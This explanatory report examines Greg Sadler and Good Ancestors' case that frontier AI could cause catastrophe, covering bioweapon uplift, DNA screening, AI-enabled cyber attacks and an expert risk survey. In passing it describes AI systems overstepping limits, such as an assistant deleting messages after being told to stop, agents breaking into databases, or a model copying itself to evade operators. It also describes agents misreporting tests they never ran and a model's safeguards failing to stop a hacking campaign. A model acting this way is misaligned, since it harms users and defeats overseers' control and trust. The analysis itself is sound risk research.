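# Greg Sadler's public case that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe

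## Who Greg Sadler is and where the argument began, to 2023

Greg Sadler is a former Australian public servant who runs Good Ancestors, a small policy charity formerly called Good Ancestors Policy. Since 2023 he has argued in opinion articles, interviews and briefings that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and that Australia is doing too little to prepare. He says AI could put biological and cyber attacks within reach of many more people, and that the companies building the systems could lose control of them. His argument grew out of an older complaint that governments prepare for the fires and floods they remember and neglect rarer events that could kill far more people.

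Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the agents that run on them (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision). A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a national or global scale, such as a pandemic.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write a thousand convincing letters to pensioners, and the software would be working as the fraudster wants. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A small-scale example would be an assistant that is tidying an inbox and keeps deleting messages after its owner tells it to stop. In a 2026 Open Forum article, *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Sadler and Emily Grundy of Good Ancestors gave a large-scale example of each: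 a system that coaches users through making biological weapons, and a model that evades its operators and copies itself.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. In his 2024 article on cyber attacks, Sadler calls such models open-source. They matter most for misuse, because once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer cannot recall it or cut off a user by closing an account.

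### From the public service to Good Ancestors

Sadler spent about 15 years in government. Sadler's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name Greg S, lists time in the Prime Minister's Department and as an adviser to the minister for Home Affairs. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which ways of doing good achieve the most; Sadler has been secretary of its Australian body.) In a 2025 funding appeal, Good Ancestors also listed senior posts on catastrophic risk reduction, the COVID-19 response, cyber and critical infrastructure security, and counter-terrorism, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The author note at Open Forum mentions disaster planning and assessing foreign interference risks. This policy and security experience is directly relevant to how a government handles a threat, but much less relevant to what an AI model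 can do in a laboratory, where Sadler has to rely on other people's research.

The charity grew out of an earlier lobbying effort. In 2021 ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave money to Nathan Ashby, an Australian reader who wanted to lobby on biosecurity and other threats to human survival. According to the archive page *Nathan Ashby*, he then founded an Institute for Effective Policy with Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings, and they sought an amendment to let a national disaster fund pay for work on longer-term risks. The effort became Good Ancestors after "some trial and tribulations", according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. Ashby recommended Sadler to carry it on, and a $65,000 grant followed in 2024, which Manifund, the platform that handles the programme's money, describes as "for lobbying in Australia". Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants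 Results 2025* announced a second grant of the same size in October 2025.

Larger sums have come from Open Philanthropy, whose *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* lists two grants totalling $582,000 over two years under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has also paid for research. Good Ancestors says it does not want any one donor to provide more than half its funding, and that about 80% of its effort now goes to AI safety. Donors who already believed that AI could be catastrophic have therefore paid for a good part of the work. This is ordinary for an advocacy group, but it is a reason to check the group's evidence at the source.

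Sadler's account of how advocacy works draws on the experience of being lobbied as an adviser. Global charities ran well-coordinated campaigns and, Sadler recalls, were extraordinarily good at getting their way. The usual example is Save the Children, which Sadler thinks has fewer people and less money than effective altruism yet has access to the leaders of dozens of countries. Sadler concludes that governments have most of the power over the problems that matter, and that an organised group can influence them without mass popular appeal if it arrives at the right time.

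Good Ancestors turned this into a method. It waits for a "policy window", when conditions make a change possible, then meets with ministers, their staff and departments (the "inside game") and works through the media and allies such as church groups and unions (the "outside game"). Good Ancestors counts it as a good sign when officials say they have heard "similar" ideas elsewhere. This is a sign of effective campaigning, but it also means that some of the agreement an official hears from apparently separate groups may come from one small office.

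In 2023 Good Ancestors made a submission to a federal consultation on "safe and responsible AI". It also helped Australians for AI Safety, a group that sent an open letter to the industry minister, Ed Husic. Sadler was the group's spokesperson. Commenting as Greg S, Sadler described the political climate before then as close to "actively hostile" to AI safety and feared that Australia would slow any international agreement. Sadler later thought there was a "real possibility" that the community's work had shaped Australia's conduct at that year's international AI safety summit, but conceded that it is hard to work out what would have happened otherwise.

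### The reasoning from disaster planning

The fullest statement of the logic behind Sadler's argument is a 2023 submission by Good Ancestors to the Department of Home Affairs on national disaster capabilities. It gives the organisation's position, not Sadler's alone, and little of it concerns AI. It starts from expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. A hazard with a 50% chance of killing 100 people in a year has an expected harm of 50 deaths, as does one with a 5% chance of killing 1,000. A planner who considers only frequency will rank the first far above the second, though both kill the same number of people on average.

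Good Ancestors then applied the sum to Australia.

| Hazard | Basis of the estimate | Expected Australian deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | 206 deaths, 1970–2017 | 4.3 |
| Bushfires | 825 deaths, 1901–2011 | 7.5 |
| Floods | 1,859 deaths, 1900–2015 | 16 |
| Heatwaves | 354 deaths, 2000–2018 | 20 |
| Famine after a huge volcanic eruption | 26,000 deaths, once in 625 years | 42 |
| Pandemics | Average toll of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza, once a century | 190 |
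| Nuclear war, higher estimate | 16 million deaths, 1% chance a year | 156,000 |
| Nuclear war, cautious estimate | About 0.1% chance a year, allowing for Australia's remoteness | 7,000 |

Good Ancestors called this "the crudest possible sketch" and thought it might be right to within a factor of ten. Rare events dominate even if a reader leaves out the nuclear rows. Pandemics and volcanic famine together come to 232 deaths a year, nearly five times the total of about 48 for the four familiar hazards at the top, and pandemics at least have a historical record. The size of the imbalance depends on which nuclear estimate is used, since the two differ by a factor of more than twenty.

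Statisticians call this pattern a long-tailed distribution, in which small events are common but a few enormous ones cause most of the damage. It also appears within single hazards. Australia has many hundreds of bushfires a year, but three fires (Black Saturday, Ash Wednesday and Black Friday) account for a substantial portion of all its bushfire deaths.

The second step in the argument is that the next dollar would do more good if spent on catastrophic hazards than on fires and floods. The best projects for fires and floods have already been paid for, whereas almost nobody has funded the best projects against catastrophic hazards. Good Ancestors suggested that spending on catastrophic hazards could be more than 1,000 times better value. The nearest thing to support for that number is a comparison of costs. A single flood levee can cost over $100 million, while writing and rehearsing a plan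 for a catastrophe probably costs under $1 million a year. Nobody has measured how many lives the plan would save.

AI has no row in the table, and it would be hard to add one. Floods have a death toll and a frequency, and pandemics have a few data points. For a catastrophe that starts with frontier AI, both the death toll and the likelihood have to come from forecasts, experiments or analogy. The disaster-planning argument is a good reason to look at such a risk, but it cannot be used to estimate its size.

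### The October 2023 article

Sadler's first piece on the subject in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, applied this logic to intelligence policy. *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar* was prompted by a review of Australia's ten intelligence agencies that the government had announced the month before. The site lists it among Sadler's articles, but it is written throughout as "we", so its claims are safest read as a joint position.

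Concern about such risks already existed in Canberra. In 2020 Mike Pezzullo, then the senior official at Home Affairs, gave a self-described "apocalyptic" list of dangers that included AI and synthetic biology (The Diplomat, *Can Apocalypse Be Dealt With*, 2020). But Nick Warner, who led the Office of National Intelligence (ONI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, said in a 2019 interview that worst-case scenarios were "exactly what we don't do", because they would probably alarm people needlessly. The climate policy blog Climate Code Red (2019) published the exchange. The 2023 article was in effect a request to change this practice of avoiding worst-case scenarios.

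It proposed that the review bring global catastrophic risk within ONI's remit, either by adding a phrase to section 7 of the 2018 act that governs the office or by finding plainly that the subject was in scope. It also proposed a permanent "extreme global threats" mission inside ONI, a recurring national assessment, and a working group with the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand).

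The writers gave probabilities for three dangers. For climate change, they cited studies that estimated a 5% to 20% chance of a catastrophic event. For engineered pathogens, they cited a forecast by biological-risk experts of an 8% chance that one could kill more than a hundred million people by 2050. For nuclear war, they gave an annual probability of about 1%, which they called roughly a coin toss by 2100. That description is accurate if the risk stays at 1% a year for 77 years, because the chance of at least one war is then 1 − 0.99⁷⁷, or about 54%.

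The nuclear passage is still a little misleading. It first describes a full-scale war between the United States and Russia that kills five billion people, then gives the probability of any nuclear war, which could be far smaller. In its submission to Home Affairs the same year, Good Ancestors treated about 0.1% a year as the more commonly held estimate for a war that kills five billion. At that rate the chance by 2100 is around 7%, which is still alarming but far below 50%.

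The writers gave AI no probability of its own. They treated it mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. They said it "might accelerate" the timeline for engineered pathogens, and they wanted early assessments of AI's effect on nuclear stability and of AI-enabled cyber weapons. They also asked the domestic security agency, ASIO, to watch whether AI and biotechnology tools could boost terrorists' capability. Nearly all of these concerns are about misuse or states' military use of AI. The writers raised loss of control only through other people's warnings, quoting a US intelligence report that mentions "runaway AI" and referring in passing to experts who had raised the risk of extinction. The biological and cyber concerns became full articles in 2024, and loss of control became central later.

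The government released the review on 21 March 2025. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025), the review found that the agencies had succeeded in protecting the national interest and recommended investing in further capability. The Strategist's *AI is reshaping security, and the intelligence review sets good direction* (2025) described most of the review's 67 recommendations as incremental adjustments. The reviewers, Heather Smith and Richard Maude, discussed technology, climate change and "other transnational issues" in their chapter on the global context. That chapter grouped dangers by subject, whereas the 2023 article had called for a category defined by the size of the harm.

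### Can anyone measure such risks?

Warner's remark about needless alarm is a mild form of the usual objection, which sceptics put more strongly. They say that forecasts quickly lose accuracy beyond a few years and that experts tend to overrate dangers in their own field. Human extinction has never happened, they argue, so there is no past frequency on which to base an estimate, and most AI disaster scenarios depend on several assumptions that might each be false. They add that fraud, biased algorithms and fake videos are hurting people now, and that officials who spend time on a speculative catastrophe have less time for these problems.

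The recorded reply on measurement comes from Good Ancestors, which wrote that where a risk assessment finds uncertainty, "we should treat that as a cause for ...". The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a planner cannot tell whether an annual risk is 0.1% or 1% and gives the two equal weight. The average is 0.55%, more than five times the lower figure, so uncertainty pushes the sensible estimate towards the bad end. But the same arithmetic lets any sufficiently frightening guess dominate the answer, however thin the evidence for it. It seems to justify cheap first steps, such as an assessment or a rehearsed plan, much more readily than expensive ones, and most of the steps requested in the 2023 article were cheap.

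The point about extinction is also weaker against Sadler's case than against some others, because a catastrophe need not threaten the whole species. Pandemics have killed millions within living memory. How much AI adds to the danger remains uncertain, though experiments could answer part of that question.

Good Ancestors' 2023 submission, *Safe and Responsible AI*, asked for action on both present harms and frontier risks. It named misinformation and algorithmic bias as present harms, personalised scams and deepfakes as harms that AI would intensify, and dangerous new capabilities and "rogue AIs" as new sources of risk. Australian officials have since taken much the same position. The federal minister Andrew Charlton has said that good policy keeps near-term and frontier risks in view "without letting either one crowd out the other". Kate Conroy, the head of Australia's AI Safety Institute,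 plans to work on both, according to ADM+S, a research centre that studies automated decision-making. Working on both is a fair answer to the charge that attention to one must distract from the other, but it leaves open how to divide a limited budget, and the critics still have a point about that.

### The main articles in order

All of these appeared in The Strategist, and Open Forum, an Australian policy site, republished several of them.

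- October 2023: *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar*
- November 2024: *AI, bioterrorism and the urgent need for Australian action*
- December 2024: *Using open-source AI, sophisticated cyber operations will proliferate*
- April 2025: *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*
- June 2025: *Stability, alliances and renewables: Australia is the place for AI computing*
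- September 2025: *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*
- February 2026, with Emily Grundy: *China has an AI crisis plan; Australia should too*

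## Biological and cyber attacks: the 2024 articles and the evidence since

The 2023 article treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. In late 2024, The Strategist published articles on two of those dangers. Sadler wrote *AI, Bioterrorism, and the Urgent Need for Australian Action* (2024) alone, and wrote the article on cyber attacks with the mathematician Daniel Murfet. Both depend on the idea that everyone else has been protected because few people have had the skill to mount the worst attacks, and that AI is about to change this.

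### The argument about biology

Sadler began by claiming that only a "top-notch scientist" could create a pathogen at the time. He wrote that experts worried AI would give tens of thousands of people the same ability within a few years. Meanwhile, the DNA needed to make a virus had become easy to get. When scientists published the smallpox genome in 1994, nobody had the means to misuse it. By 2002 researchers had made poliovirus from mail-order DNA, and in 2018 others reported making horsepox the same way.

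If knowledge is becoming easier to get and DNA can be ordered by post, the DNA supplier is a convenient place to intervene. In gene synthesis screening, the supplier checks who the customer is and what sequence they have ordered. Sadler wanted Australia to require screening through import rules that the agriculture and health ministers already administered. His proposal would regulate DNA rather than AI. Screening would also obstruct a trained biologist who had never used a chatbot, so an official who doubts Sadler's forecast about AI could still support it.

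Much of the article concerns laboratory accidents, and AI plays little part in that argument. Australia has four of the world's roughly 51 laboratories at the highest containment level, and Sadler objected that the regulator inspects them for recertification only once every three years, under guidelines from 2007. He cited a US comparison in which more tightly regulated laboratories had an accidental infection rate 6.5 times lower. The comparison can't show that regulation caused the difference, since those laboratories may have had better-trained staff anyway.

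The claim about AI rests on two studies. In one, from 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a model built to discover drugs and had it look for harmful substances instead. Sadler wrote that they asked it for "new pathogens" and that it generated 40,000 "potentially lethal molecules" in six hours. But the experiment concerned toxic chemicals such as nerve agents, which contain no DNA and can't spread from person to person. It is evidence about chemical weapons, which gene synthesis screening would not stop anyone from making. The model also produced only a list of molecules, and someone would still have had to make them.

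The other study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), is more relevant. It describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three small groups without a scientific background spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, and identified suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The chatbots' safeguards seldom hindered the groups.

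Sadler reported this accurately but didn't mention how limited the exercise was. Soice and colleagues call it "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group worked with a search engine alone, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added, and nobody did any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues also wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to cause a pandemic, though they attributed this mostly to how little the public knows about which viruses would cause one.

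Sadler also overstated what the United States had done. He wrote that, since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "all DNA manufacturers have obligations to screen orders going to the US". The order directed federal agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework, but it put no general duty on suppliers. In June 2026 American scientists, technologists and former officials were still asking for such a duty in an open letter, reported in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also recommended ways to "establish enforceable domestic requirements".

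President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, as Sadler had predicted. But the global norm Sadler wanted Australia to help sustain was weaker than he suggested. The gap in screening is therefore larger, and Australia would have been leading more than catching up.

### The letter of May 2026

About a year and a half later, Sadler signed an open letter that made the same request in more detail. More than 125 people signed it, including the philosopher Toby Ord, students and a teacher, so the wording isn't Sadler's alone. The letter went to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, on 4 May 2026, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released a copy under freedom of information law.

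The signatories made three requests:

- Every import permit for synthetic DNA or RNA should require the importer to use a supplier that screens orders and, when a sequence raises concern, checks who the customer is.
- People who apply for higher-risk permits should be a priority for the "fit and proper person" test, a background check that already exists in law.
- The agriculture department should review the whole regime, including DNA made inside Australia and benchtop synthesisers, the machines that let a laboratory make its own.

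They argued that the screening condition needs no new legislation and would cost little, because the leading suppliers already screen voluntarily.

The Department of Agriculture's *Importing nucleic acid* supports their description of the rules, at least as of its last update in May 2023. Importers need a permit for synthetic material that matches sequences from microbes, and the department considers what the material codes for and how the importer will use it. The guidance contains no condition about the supplier's own checks. Adding one would close only part of the gap, because someone planning an attack might not apply for a permit or might lie about the order. The condition would probably do more good by giving foreign suppliers who want Australian customers a reason to screen everyone.

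The signatories went further on AI than Sadler had in 2024, when he expected the barrier of expertise to fall within a few years. They wrote that knowledge used to be the main constraint and "That has changed." As evidence, they cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large international group, for the claim that general-purpose AI can give expert-level guidance on biological and chemical weapons. They also cited the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, on which one model beat 94% of the experts, and a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which found safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

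These figures concern different kinds of AI. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates chatbots, which could bring existing knowledge to more people, from specialised tools for designing biological molecules. The design tools are mostly useful to people who already know some biology. The 3% figure is about these specialised tools, so it has little to do with whether a novice can now do an expert's work. It also doesn't measure how many of the 375 tools could cause serious harm, and harmless tools don't need safeguards. Some Australian researchers in the field thought the specialised tools were the bigger worry, as suggested by the title of The Conversation's *Chatbots won’t help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (2024) and its subtitle, which adds that other AI systems "just might".

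The 94% result is striking and concerns general-purpose models, but it measures how well they answer questions, and an attacker would need to get the work done in a laboratory.

### What happened when novices tried

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published more than two months before the letter, but the signatories did not cite their results. In an eight-week trial in the middle of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Each participant worked alone, without instructions, in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic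 sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task, everyone included | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

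So few people finished that the trial doesn't prove AI was useless. The results are compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from about a quarter to 2.6. People with AI got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the people with AI rated AI as less helpful by the end than they had near the start.

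This is the best evidence for mid-2025 models on the claim that matters most to Sadler, and it counts against the letter's flat statement that the constraint had gone. The models apparently did much better on a virology test than their users did in a laboratory. Part of the difference is tacit knowledge, the feel for a technique that people acquire by practising it. Another part is that the models often got details wrong in the task that most needed precision.

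Still, five novices finished without any AI, which suggests that expertise was less of a barrier than Sadler described, at least for someone with a good laboratory and two months. The trial also provides little evidence about teams, or about people with some training who need help at one difficult point. Models have advanced a great deal since the summer of 2025, and a null result for older models can't establish an upper limit on how much newer ones could help. By November 2025, Good Ancestors was telling the government that leading developers thought their models, without safeguards, might be able to help a novice build a biological weapon. The developers' judgement is a reason for concern, but finding out what novices can actually do would require repeating the trial with current models.

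Screening is cheap enough that even a modest effect could justify it, and opinion seems to have roughly settled on that view. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the American letter of June 2026, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' support matters more because they would have to do the screening, while AI developers have an obvious reason to favour a control on another industry's product.

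Collins does not appear to have answered the Australian letter in public. The clearest signs of the government's thinking predate the letter, and they suggest that officials were evidently aware of the gap it describes but in less of a hurry to close it. In November 2025 a government correspondent told Good Ancestors that they had "followed up with the Department re synthetic DNA". Minutes released by the Department of Home Affairs record officials' view that current regulations gave "a certain level of protection for now" but might need fine-tuning. Minutes dated 30 January 2026 record agriculture officials saying that the traditional DNA companies had a good record of screening, but that falling costs had brought new firms into the market. Officials also noted that the Trump administration was encouraging friendly countries to consider screening, so American interest had continued after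 Biden's order ended.

### The argument about cyber attacks

A biological attacker needs physical materials, which someone can check in transit, while a cyber attacker may need only software. In *Using Open-Source AI, Sophisticated Cyber Operations Will Proliferate* (2024), Sadler and Murfet assumed that nobody could stop the software from spreading.

Sadler and Murfet began with scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve steadily and fairly predictably as developers use more computing power and data. Reasoning models had recently added a way to get better results after training. OpenAI's o1 did better on hard problems when it had more time to work on them. Sadler and Murfet noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI expected systems beyond the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields as early as 2026. Even if this was optimistic, they wrote, it was reasonable to expect transformative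 AI within the decade. Australia's cyber security strategy, which runs to 2030, mentioned AI only briefly and described innovation as "near impossible to predict".

They next pointed to the spread of open-weight models, which they said were just months behind the best commercial systems. One of their two examples supports this. The Chinese company DeepSeek had previewed a reasoning model about two months after OpenAI's, and it published a full version in January 2025, as they predicted. Their other example is weaker, because GPT-4 was already 16 months old when Meta's Llama 3.1 matched it in July 2024.

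Together, these trends would let an attacker run thousands of copies of an expert-level model day and night. The copies would look for weaknesses, write and test code to exploit them, and adapt when defenders responded. In the article's boldest forecast, Sadler and Murfet thought attackers with a powerful open-weight model could develop and launch operations as sophisticated as Stuxnet "in days", though they gave no date for this. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, took large teams of specialists months or years to build.

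Sadler and Murfet answered several objections. One was that developers will run out of good training data, and they replied that the best estimates put this relatively far off. Another was that developers would keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, which they thought unlikely given open-weight releases, poor security at the laboratories and the ease of getting round a model's restrictions. They took more seriously the point that AI also helps defenders, but said that defenders would benefit only if they understood the size of the problem and acted on it. Because Sadler and Murfet expected the models to spread anyway, they wanted Australia to use them, by bringing AI safety researchers together with the security agencies and setting up an AI safety institute.

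The proposals are modest compared with the forecast. If attackers could produce another Stuxnet in days, a research institute would be a slow response.

### How the forecasts have held up

Less than a year later, in November 2025, Anthropic reported a case that partly matched the forecast. It said it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude to do most of the hacking. According to a summary that Good Ancestors sent to the government, which is in the files from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. It found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value, while humans mainly approved the important decisions. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into several.

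This strongly supports the prediction that AI would soon take over work that had needed skilled people. In February 2024, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* judged that language models did not appear to beat existing tools at finding flaws. By December 2025, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described fully autonomous attacks as apparently unavoidable.

The campaign is weaker support for the rest of the article. Claude is not an open-weight model, so Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and cut them off. The attackers were also backed by a state, and states could already hire hackers, so the campaign doesn't show that a "broader pool" of people can carry out sophisticated operations. Espionage against 30 organisations, with a few successes, also falls far short of Stuxnet. The case does support the warning about safeguards, since those on a leading commercial model didn't stop the group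 from using it.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Researchers call this the offence-defence balance, meaning how much one side has to invest to beat the other. When Sadler and Murfet were writing, informed opinion leaned against them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2024), published two months earlier, concluded that AI gave defenders a significant advantage in the near term. Defenders know their own systems and can search them for weaknesses first. The institute also thought AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks but not yet making new kinds possible.

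Later work rated attackers' chances higher. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) starts from the problem that a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Automated security tools used to need little computing power, so defenders could run them everywhere. The most capable AI now needs a lot of computing power for each task, which could favour an attacker who concentrates it on one target. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the supply of skilled people has limited the number of attacks, and AI that replaces those people could lead to far more.

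That paper is about organisations at the "trailing edge", which are slow to modernise. A small hospital with an old system gains little when Microsoft fixes a flaw if nobody installs the update. An attacker can study the update to learn where the flaw was. AI could therefore help large software companies defend themselves and leave many of their customers worse off. That fits Sadler and Murfet's reply to the optimists, that AI helps only defenders who act.

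## Expert estimates and loss of control, 2025

The 2024 articles were about people who use AI to attack others. In 2025 Sadler gave more weight to loss of control, which can happen without an attacker, and tried to quantify it. He began the year with a narrower request, for a government body that could test the most capable models.

### The case for an institute

Sadler signed the April 2025 article alone. In the version Open Forum published as *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, Sadler wrote that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 agreement between governments, that had not kept its commitment to create an AI safety institute. Sadler argued that breaking a promise to Britain, South Korea and the European Union seemed especially unwise while other international norms were weakening.

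The rest of the argument was about who would examine these models if Australia didn't. The United States was deregulating its technology industry and racing China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical system that would rival human thinking. Sadler inferred that American developers would do less on their own to address the dangers. Australia could rely on its allies' testing, but countries had used such dependence as leverage in other areas of security. That August, for example, Britain's institute found several ways around the safeguards on OpenAI's new model, GPT-5. Australians could read about the result for free, but Australia had no institute of its own to check the finding or look for other problems.

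An institute also carried less political risk than the Australian AI Act that Sadler favoured. In March 2025 an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI, so a new law might become part of a trade dispute. A body that only tests and advises would give the companies little to complain about, but it would also have no power to compel them to act.

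Sadler quoted Toby Ord, the Australian philosopher at Oxford who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to human survival. Ord warned that Australia might have "little say" over systems that will increasingly affect its future. According to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, the statement came from an open letter that Sadler also signed. Ord is a well-known researcher in this field, but his endorsement came from within the same campaign.

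Sadler also claimed that Australians were more worried about AI than people in any other country with data on the question. The claim goes back at least to January, when Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) put the share of worried Australians at 69%, "the highest level globally". The published summary doesn't name the survey, so readers can't check the question or the list of countries. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* says more softly that Australians are more concerned "than most populations". This is easier to defend, since the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) cites a Stanford index that groups Australia with the United States, Germany and Britain as the least optimistic countries.

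General worry about AI may also have little to do with catastrophe. In August 2025, Good Ancestors told the Department of Home Affairs that people's first reaction to AI is often concern about hacks and scams targeting older Australians.

### The survey of 64 experts

Good Ancestors published its own evidence, the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, on 19 August 2025, with Sadler as lead author and Luke Freeman as a co-author. *Horizon 2* (2025), a cyber security submission that the charity sent to Home Affairs ten days later, gives the fullest account of the results. In September, Sadler and a co-author presented the main findings in *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published in The Strategist.

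Sixty-four experts assessed five threats:

- **Unreliable agent actions:** an agent tries to do what the user wanted and fails, for example by reporting the results of a security test that it never ran.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently does something the user didn't want, such as breaking into a confidential database while researching a market.
- **Open-weight misuse:** someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards in order to do harm.
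- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model makes it easier for more people to mount cyber attacks or build weapons of mass destruction.
- **Loss of control:** a developer can no longer contain its model, perhaps because the model copies itself or rewrites its own code.

The survey took its scales from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), which scores the worst plausible version of each hazard from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The lowest impact band covers one to eight deaths and the highest more than 1,000, with matching bands for injuries and economic cost. Good Ancestors kept the bands and converted the costs to Australian dollars. "Moderate" harm therefore begins at about nine deaths or $20 million, and "catastrophic" harm means more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion.

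British officials estimate the chance of the worst-case scenario itself. Good Ancestors instead had the Australian experts estimate the chance that a threat would cause moderate harm or worse within five years, and separately judge how severe the harm could be.

The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority. They thought it 40–50% likely to cause such harm within five years, and estimated that it would then cause 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage, each year in Australia. They thought loss of control only 10–20% likely to cause such harm, but their median rating of its severity was "catastrophic".

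| Threat | Rated moderate or worse harm as likely (55% or more) | Expected more than 40 deaths or $200 million in damage if it happened | Called government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

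The experts mostly expected unreliable agents to cause harm soon, and thought loss of control much less likely but far worse. The 93% figure is less informative than it looks because Australia had hardly any measures aimed at loss of control, so even someone who thought it a remote danger could have called them inadequate.

Good Ancestors' public accounts of the survey don't explain how it chose the experts. Australians for AI Safety's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), describes them as coming from top universities, law firms and AI labs. Two of the three contributors it quotes work on AI safety or AI governance, and the third is a philosopher. People who already worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey on AI threats, especially one from a group that campaigns on the subject. With only 64 respondents, replacing a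 few of them could also have moved a median into the next band.

A larger study offers partial support. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). The survey covered 24 risks over three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists dangerous capabilities and "weapons & cyberattacks" among the five most severe harms over the next five years, which fits the Australian experts' top priority. Loss of control isn't among the five under that name.

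The two studies are not fully independent. Alexander Saeri of MIT FutureTech contributed to the Australian survey. Michael Noetel, the corresponding author of the larger study, had appeared alongside Sadler in a statement about GPT-5, which the Journal of Cyber Policy published as *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*.

### Why the numbers don't multiply

It would be a mistake to multiply the two headline figures for access to dangerous capabilities and compare the result with the 190 deaths a year that Good Ancestors calculated for pandemics in 2023. The low ends would give 0.4 × 201, or about 80 deaths a year, and the high ends would give 0.5 × 1,000, or 500.

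The 40–50% is the chance of any harm above the moderate threshold, and a $25 million cyber attack would cross that threshold without killing anyone. The 201 to 1,000 deaths come from a separate judgement. Suppose the chance of crossing the threshold is 45%, and that nine in ten such events are costly cyber attacks with no deaths, while the tenth is an attack that kills 600 people a year. The expected toll is then 0.45 × 0.1 × 600, or 27 deaths a year. Multiplying the headline figures, 0.45 × 600, would give 270.

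The time periods don't match either, since the likelihood covers five years and the deaths are annual. Also, an expert who expected $5 billion in damage and no deaths would have chosen the same severity band as one who expected 600 deaths.

The estimate could also err in the other direction, because the severity figure is a median and 42% of the experts chose the band above it, which has no upper limit. Even a small chance of an attack with hundreds of thousands of deaths would pull the average far above the median. Experts in the larger study also divided their probabilities between catastrophic and middling outcomes, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* presents as a sign of doubt about the scale of harm. The Australian survey is a reasonable record of which threats its respondents feared most, but nobody can derive a death toll from it.

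### The argument about loss of control

In the September article, Sadler and the co-author called a 10–20% chance of losing control "far from a remote chance". This is technically right on the British scale, where "remote chance" means 5% or less, but the scale's label for a 10–20% risk is "highly unlikely".

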